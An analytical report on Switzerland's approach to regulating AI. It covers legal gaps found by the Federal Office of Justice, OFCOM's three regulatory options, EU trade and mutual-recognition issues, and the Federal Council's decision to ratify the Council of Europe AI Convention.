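| Sex | The Gender Equality Act forbids direct and indirect discrimination |
| Genetic make-up | A federal act forbids discrimination |
| Disability | The disability act does not cover private employment in general; in late 2024 the Federal Council proposed extending it to all employment |
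| Ethnicity, religion or age | Mainly the general protection of personality in private law |

Even a woman with a claim under the Gender Equality Act would have difficulty proving that an AI system discriminated against her in hiring. She can demand written reasons for her rejection and compensation of up to three months' pay. But the Act makes discrimination easier to prove in matters such as pay and dismissal, not in hiring, so she would have to show that a system she cannot inspect put her at a disadvantage because of her sex.

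Legal scholars had described these gaps before the office wrote its analysis. Vincent Martenet and Samantha Besson, for example, found the protection between private parties patchy, whether or not AI is involved. In June 2024 Florent Thouvenin and Stephanie Volz of the University of Zurich called for a general ban on discrimination, a rule against discriminatory data processing in the FADP and an easier burden of proof. The office agrees that AI will worsen and speed up the existing problems and affect whole groups at once. But it considers a general ban a political question that goes beyond AI, because protection should not depend on whether a machine or a person discriminates. The Federal Council had rejected most of a set of similar recommendations in 2016.

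The Convention would do little to settle this disagreement. Article 10 requires states to ensure equality and non-discrimination in line with the law that already applies to them. Protection against discrimination by AI should be as effective as protection against discrimination in other situations. Where the general protection is weak, as it is for an older applicant at a private company, this standard is low. Ratification would help this applicant mainly through Articles 8 and 16, which could make discrimination easier to discover.

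### Copyright, patents, liability, labour and criminal law

The Federal Office of Justice also examined several fields that neither the Convention nor the EU's AI Act covers fully. It found that existing law can answer most of the questions that AI raises in those fields.

Copyright is the least settled area. Developers train AI models on large numbers of texts, images and recordings, and it is unclear when Swiss law requires them to get permission from the rights holders. The Copyright Act allows copying for scientific research if a technical process requires it, but it is doubtful how far this covers a company training a commercial model. In March 2025 the Council of States, parliament's upper house, adopted a motion by Petra Gössi to better protect journalistic and other works against use by AI providers. A motion instructs the government to act but does not change the law.

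According to the analysis, patent law does not currently need new rules. The main question is whether an AI system can be an inventor. In June 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that it cannot, in a case about a system called DABUS.

The office considers the general law of civil liability flexible enough for AI. An injured person must usually prove damage, fault and a causal link, which can be hard if nobody can explain what a system did. The office took into account the European Commission's proposal for an AI liability directive, which was meant to make such claims easier. On 11 February 2025, the day before the overview appeared, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It did so later that year, which leaves Switzerland with no EU model to follow on this point.

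The office does see a need to modernise product liability law. Swiss law follows the EU's 1985 directive, which was written before most products contained software. The EU has replaced that directive with one that expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unless Switzerland revises its act, a person injured by faulty AI software will then have a clearer claim in Germany than in Switzerland.

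The office found specific gaps in labour law. Existing rules protect employees' health, personality and data, and restrict systems that monitor their behaviour. People disagree about whether employees should have more say when their employer introduces AI. A 2023 motion by Barbara Gysi called for stronger rights to participate.

Criminal law is mostly adequate, because most offences do not depend on the tool the offender uses. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be guilty of identity misuse, an offence in force since September 2023. Deciding who is responsible is harder when an automated system causes harm that nobody intended, a problem the office illustrates with automated driving.

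Transparency rules adopted for the Convention would often help in these fields too. An injured person who can find out how a system works has a better chance of proving their case.

### What the October 2025 papers added

The workshop papers were preparatory reading for the participants, not a draft law. They mostly repeat the 2024 findings, but go further on decisions in which AI plays only a part, like the recruiter's in the example. In 2024 the office mostly treated extending the data protection rules to such decisions as an open question. A year later it wrote that legislation to cover them appeared necessary.

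Under Article 16 of the convention, states must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they regard as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Bundesamt für Justiz argues that a statutory ban would be largely symbolic for public authorities. The constitution already forbids them to interfere with fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate the core of a right, and parliament could repeal an ordinary ban at any time. Companies are not subject to these constitutional limits, so parliament would have to ban specific uses by law. The office mentions emotion recognition and social scoring as candidates, but leaves the choice to politicians.

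The office was at first doubtful about self-regulation but later set out practical options for it. It distinguished codes that an industry writes itself from co-regulation, in which the state takes part. Parliament could set general principles in a statute and leave the details, such as how to carry out an impact assessment, to technical standards. Alternatively, an authority could approve a code written by an industry. Swiss data protection law already has mechanisms of this kind, but none exist yet for AI. The office left open how much legal force such standards and codes should have.

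## Which options did the report weigh, and what followed?

OFCOM used the background studies to sketch three approaches to regulating AI, and judged them against three objectives:

- **Innovation:** companies and researchers should have room to develop AI and access to the markets they need, and imports should face as few barriers as possible.
- **Fundamental rights:** protection should keep pace with the technology. OFCOM includes economic freedom here, which the Swiss constitution guarantees.
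- **Public trust:** AI systems should be reliable, and people should be able to understand how they reach decisions and know how to use them.

The objectives can conflict, although the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) calls them complementary. A rejected job applicant can appeal to equal treatment and the company to economic freedom, both of which are fundamental rights. It is also less certain than OFCOM suggests that a secure legal framework can make people trust AI more. A footnote cites a 2024 survey in which the Swiss public had rather little confidence in the state to regulate AI appropriately.

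### The three approaches

Each approach includes everything in the one before it.

The least ambitious option was to continue regulating AI sector by sector. Specialist offices would adjust the laws in their own fields, and parliament could still amend cross-sector laws such as the FADP. Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention, and nobody would coordinate the response to problems that all sectors share, such as transparency. OFCOM expected this option to produce extra legislative work, diverging solutions and gaps.

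The middle approach was to ratify the Convention. Sectoral work would continue, but with some federal coordination and new rules on transparency, impact assessment and oversight, the areas where the Federal Office of Justice had found the main gaps. Parliament would have to approve ratification, and 50,000 voters could then force a referendum. OFCOM described two ways to put the Convention into Swiss law, one minimal and one more extensive.

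The most ambitious approach added product rules modelled on the EU's AI Act. Switzerland would copy the Act's risk levels and impose the matching duties on both companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. OFCOM thought a separate law would probably be the best way to do this. Switzerland would end up with almost as much AI regulation as an EU member state.

Because the approaches build on each other, OFCOM did not assess some combinations as separate approaches. For example, Switzerland could pass a general law on AI transparency without ratifying the Convention, or adopt the AI Act's requirements for a few kinds of exported product without adopting the rest of the Act.

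### Minimum or more extensive implementation

Either form of implementation would need some cross-sector rules. The main difference is how much the state would ask of private companies.

| | Minimum | More extensive |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | AI systems that the state uses | Possibly private companies' systems too |
| Information duties | Possibly extended from fully to partly automated decisions | No further step specified |
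| Discrimination | Possible further measures, without extending fundamental rights | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private parties |
| Impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited group of private ones, in less detail | A wider group, in more detail, possibly with an authority's confirmation |
| Supervisors | Existing bodies, which could investigate but not issue orders or penalties under the new rules | Possible powers to issue orders and penalties |
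| Coordination | An existing agency or a network of existing bodies | Possibly a new coordination office |

Even the minimum version could change a lot for individuals. If parliament extended the information duties to partly automated decisions, a company might have to tell job applicants that software had ranked them, even when a recruiter made the final choice.

The minimum version is weakest on supervision. The data protection commissioner and FINMA would keep their existing powers, but a body that can investigate a breach of the new rules but cannot act on it may lack the powers the Convention requires.

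### The trade argument: a Swiss saw with an AI safety component

The strongest economic reason to copy the AI Act is access to the EU market. For example, a Swiss company might make an industrial saw with an AI system that monitors the blade through a camera and stops it when a hand comes too close. If an independent body already has to check this type of saw before the company may sell it, the AI Act would class the AI system as high-risk, because it is a safety component of a product that requires such a check.

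Under the MRA, a Swiss body can check the saw against Swiss rules, the EU accepts the result, and the manufacturer does not need an EU representative. But the MRA does not cover the AI Act's requirements. According to OFCOM, once those requirements applied, a body in the EU would have to do a second assessment for the AI part. The manufacturer would also have to appoint an EU representative for the AI aspects and print the importer's address on the packaging.

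Copying the AI Act into Swiss law would not by itself oblige the EU to accept Swiss assessments. Switzerland and the EU would also have to extend the MRA to AI, and the EU would agree only if Swiss law imposed equivalent duties. Matching rules were not enough for medical devices. Switzerland adopted rules equivalent to the EU's new ones, but the EU refused to update the MRA because talks on wider institutional questions had stalled. As a result, Swiss device manufacturers have needed an EU assessment and an EU representative since 2021. OFCOM warned that the same could happen to machinery and toys, whether or not they contain AI.

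The MRA covers about two-thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial products by value, and the AI Act affects 12 of the MRA's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because products without AI are unaffected and OFCOM does not know how many products in the 12 sectors contain it. The Act also applies only indirectly to two of the sectors, motor vehicles and tractors, because the EU must first write the requirements into its separate vehicle rules.

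OFCOM expected the second assessments to start in August 2027, the date in the AI Act as adopted. It thought the MRA could be extended only after a new package of Swiss-EU agreements had entered into force, in 2028 at the earliest. On those dates, Swiss exporters would have faced a gap of at least several months whatever the Federal Council chose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for AI in products until August 2028 at the latest, which could shorten or close the gap.

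Switzerland and the EU concluded the talks on that package in December 2024, although the overview describes them as still under way. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss–EU package* (2025), a press release of 15 October 2025, the government expected to submit the package to parliament in March 2026. The package needs parliament's approval and may go to a popular vote.

### The evidence on costs

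OFCOM had no reliable figures on the Swiss AI market and received very few replies to its questionnaire about the AI Act, so it used outside figures. It took its estimate of the EU market from Statista, a commercial data provider, which valued that market at 31.6 billion dollars and expected it to grow by 28.43% a year until 2030. Statista's growth rates for the United States and China are within 0.2 percentage points of that. AI markets in three such different economies are unlikely to grow at nearly the same rate, and the forecasts can't be as precise as their two decimal places imply.

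OFCOM relied on the EU's April 2021 impact assessment for the cost of copying the AI Act. It puts total compliance costs at 100 to 500 million euros by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Conformity assessments could add another 2–5%.

These figures are a poor guide for Switzerland because they cover the whole EU and refer to the Commission's first draft, which lacked the final Act's rules for general-purpose models. Scaling them down would require knowing how much Swiss companies invest in high-risk AI. Exporters already have to comply with the Act, so a Swiss version would mainly add costs for companies that sell only in Switzerland. The most important number is how many products that would involve, which OFCOM could not estimate.

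OFCOM assumed that continuing to regulate AI sector by sector would be cheapest, since nobody would have new coordination tasks. Elsewhere in the overview, it expects the same approach to create additional legislative work, but it does not weigh that work against the savings on coordination.

Regulatory sandboxes would be possible under any approach. OFCOM suggested examining them as a way to promote innovation, but noted that they can give the chosen companies an unfair advantage.

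### OFCOM's conclusions

OFCOM concluded that the objectives would be hard to meet if Switzerland kept regulating AI only sector by sector. Businesses would have plenty of freedom, but diverging rules would help neither fundamental rights nor public trust.

The overview was more positive about ratifying the Convention. It said coordinated rules would protect fundamental rights, though less fully in the minimum version, and effective oversight would strengthen trust. Its conclusion does not mention how ratification would affect innovation, one of the three objectives. The omission is odd because the more extensive version could require companies to register their AI systems and have an authority confirm their impact assessments.

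OFCOM thought product rules might hold back the economy "to a certain extent" and create new barriers to imports from countries outside the EU. But together with an extended mutual recognition agreement (MRA), they would make exports to the EU easier. OFCOM also thought the rules would need to stay clear and transparent to strengthen trust.

The overview names no preferred approach and ends by asking the Federal Council to make a fundamental decision. But OFCOM also wrote that the objectives "cannot be satisfactorily met with the current regulations", and anyone who accepted that would find it hard to choose the first approach.

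### What the Federal Council decided

On 12 February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law accordingly. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025), a press release from that day, adds that work on rules for particular sectors, such as health care and transport, will continue. OFCOM lists the other main points of the decision:

- Changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible.
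- General rules should be limited to areas that are central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
- Measures without legal force, such as industry agreements, should supplement the law.

The Federal Council's decision is closest to the middle approach, with a stronger preference for sectoral rules than OFCOM had described. The Federal Council did not adopt product rules modelled on the AI Act. The main points of its decision also leave open whether implementation should be minimal or more extensive.

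The overview makes a fairly good case for ratifying the Convention. It identifies duties that Swiss law does not meet and explains why problems common to several sectors would be hard to solve with separate laws for each. But the legal analysis found many of these gaps by comparing Swiss law with the Convention, so they matter most to someone who already wants to join it. The overview has no figures on how often AI systems harm people in Switzerland.

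The preference for sectoral rules has less support. OFCOM criticised a purely sectoral approach, and 80% of the agencies that answered its survey wanted more than that. The difference may be small in practice, because the government wanted the bill to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, which all apply across sectors.

Timing is a better argument against product rules than the economic evidence is. In early 2025 Switzerland could not yet extend the MRA, so copying the AI Act would have brought the costs at once and the main trade benefit later, if at all. The cost figures are too weak to show either that a Swiss version would be too expensive or that doing without one would be cheap. OFCOM recommended studying the consequences for the MRA in any case.

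### Business and its critics

economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, had argued for this course before the overview existed. The subtitle of economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), a paper published two weeks after the Federal Council ordered the overview, calls for good conditions "with proven instruments". On the day of the decision, economiesuisse welcomed the sectoral approach and the voluntary measures as far-sighted. It argued that existing laws can already deal with many questions about AI, and it called for a "Swiss way" compatible with EU rules.

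To support this, economiesuisse quoted a sentence from the overview's conclusion, where OFCOM writes that Switzerland's technology-neutral law offers a stable foundation in principle. The quotation is accurate but leaves out the next sentence, in which OFCOM writes that adjustments are already necessary and that current rules cannot satisfactorily meet the objectives.

Businesses have a stronger case on the AI Act. Many participants in OFCOM's meetings feared bureaucracy and wanted to see how EU member states applied the Act before Switzerland copied it. Some also asked Switzerland to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go further. That is a reasonable request from companies that sell in both markets, but it is an argument against a purely Swiss solution as well as a stricter one.

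Critics think the government is doing too little, too slowly. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss organisation that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, led a broad coalition that called on the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. Heimann reports in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, an interview for the news site Watson, that Angela Müller, who has headed the organisation, blames the delay on intensive lobbying.

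The pace alone does not prove that lobbying is to blame. Ratification affects several laws, and drafting the changes could take two years even without pressure from business. Civil society groups also took part in OFCOM's meetings. Still, the overview gives economiesuisse's position in the main text and the coalition's appeal only in a footnote.

The critics have a strong point about discrimination, because OFCOM considered closing the gaps in protection against discrimination by private companies only under the more extensive implementation. The government has said the bill will cover non-discrimination. It should become clear when the draft appears whether that includes private employers and landlords or mainly public authorities.

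### From the signature to the planned consultation

Albert Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the civil-society project CADE. The signature only expresses an intention to ratify.

The Federal Office of Justice is leading the drafting of the bill, and OFCOM is coordinating the legally non-binding measures. At a meeting of a federal advisory board chaired by Rösti, the media and energy industries presented ideas for self-regulation, the Swiss federal government reported.

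On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the first results, a new OFCOM survey of federal agencies and a guide to writing an AI code of conduct. The guide is for companies and industry associations, and using it is voluntary. According to OFCOM, it offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a code. It could help a company that wants to regulate itself, but it gives customers and job applicants no new rights. OFCOM was also due to complete a plan for all the non-binding measures by the end of 2026.

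The consultation on the bill is now planned for spring 2027. This looks like a delay of a few months, since the Swiss Federal Chancellery's web page *Regulation of AI* gives the end of 2026 as the date for submitting the bill for consultation. In February 2025, OFCOM said only that the ministries had to prepare a draft by then.

In February 2025 OFCOM named transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the main subjects. By October 2026 it had added risk assessment, where the Federal Office of Justice had found the biggest gap. The earlier list was not meant to be complete, so the addition may clarify the plan rather than change it.

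A consultation normally lasts at least three months. The Federal Council then has to revise the bill and send it to parliament, and voters may demand a referendum on the result. Ratification before 2028 therefore seems unlikely.

The government has been similarly cautious abroad. In Geneva in July 2026, Rösti called for international AI regulation that is as lean as possible, according to the news report *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Geneva will host an international AI summit in June 2027, and a motion in parliament called for international rules on severe AI risks. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November 2026, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).
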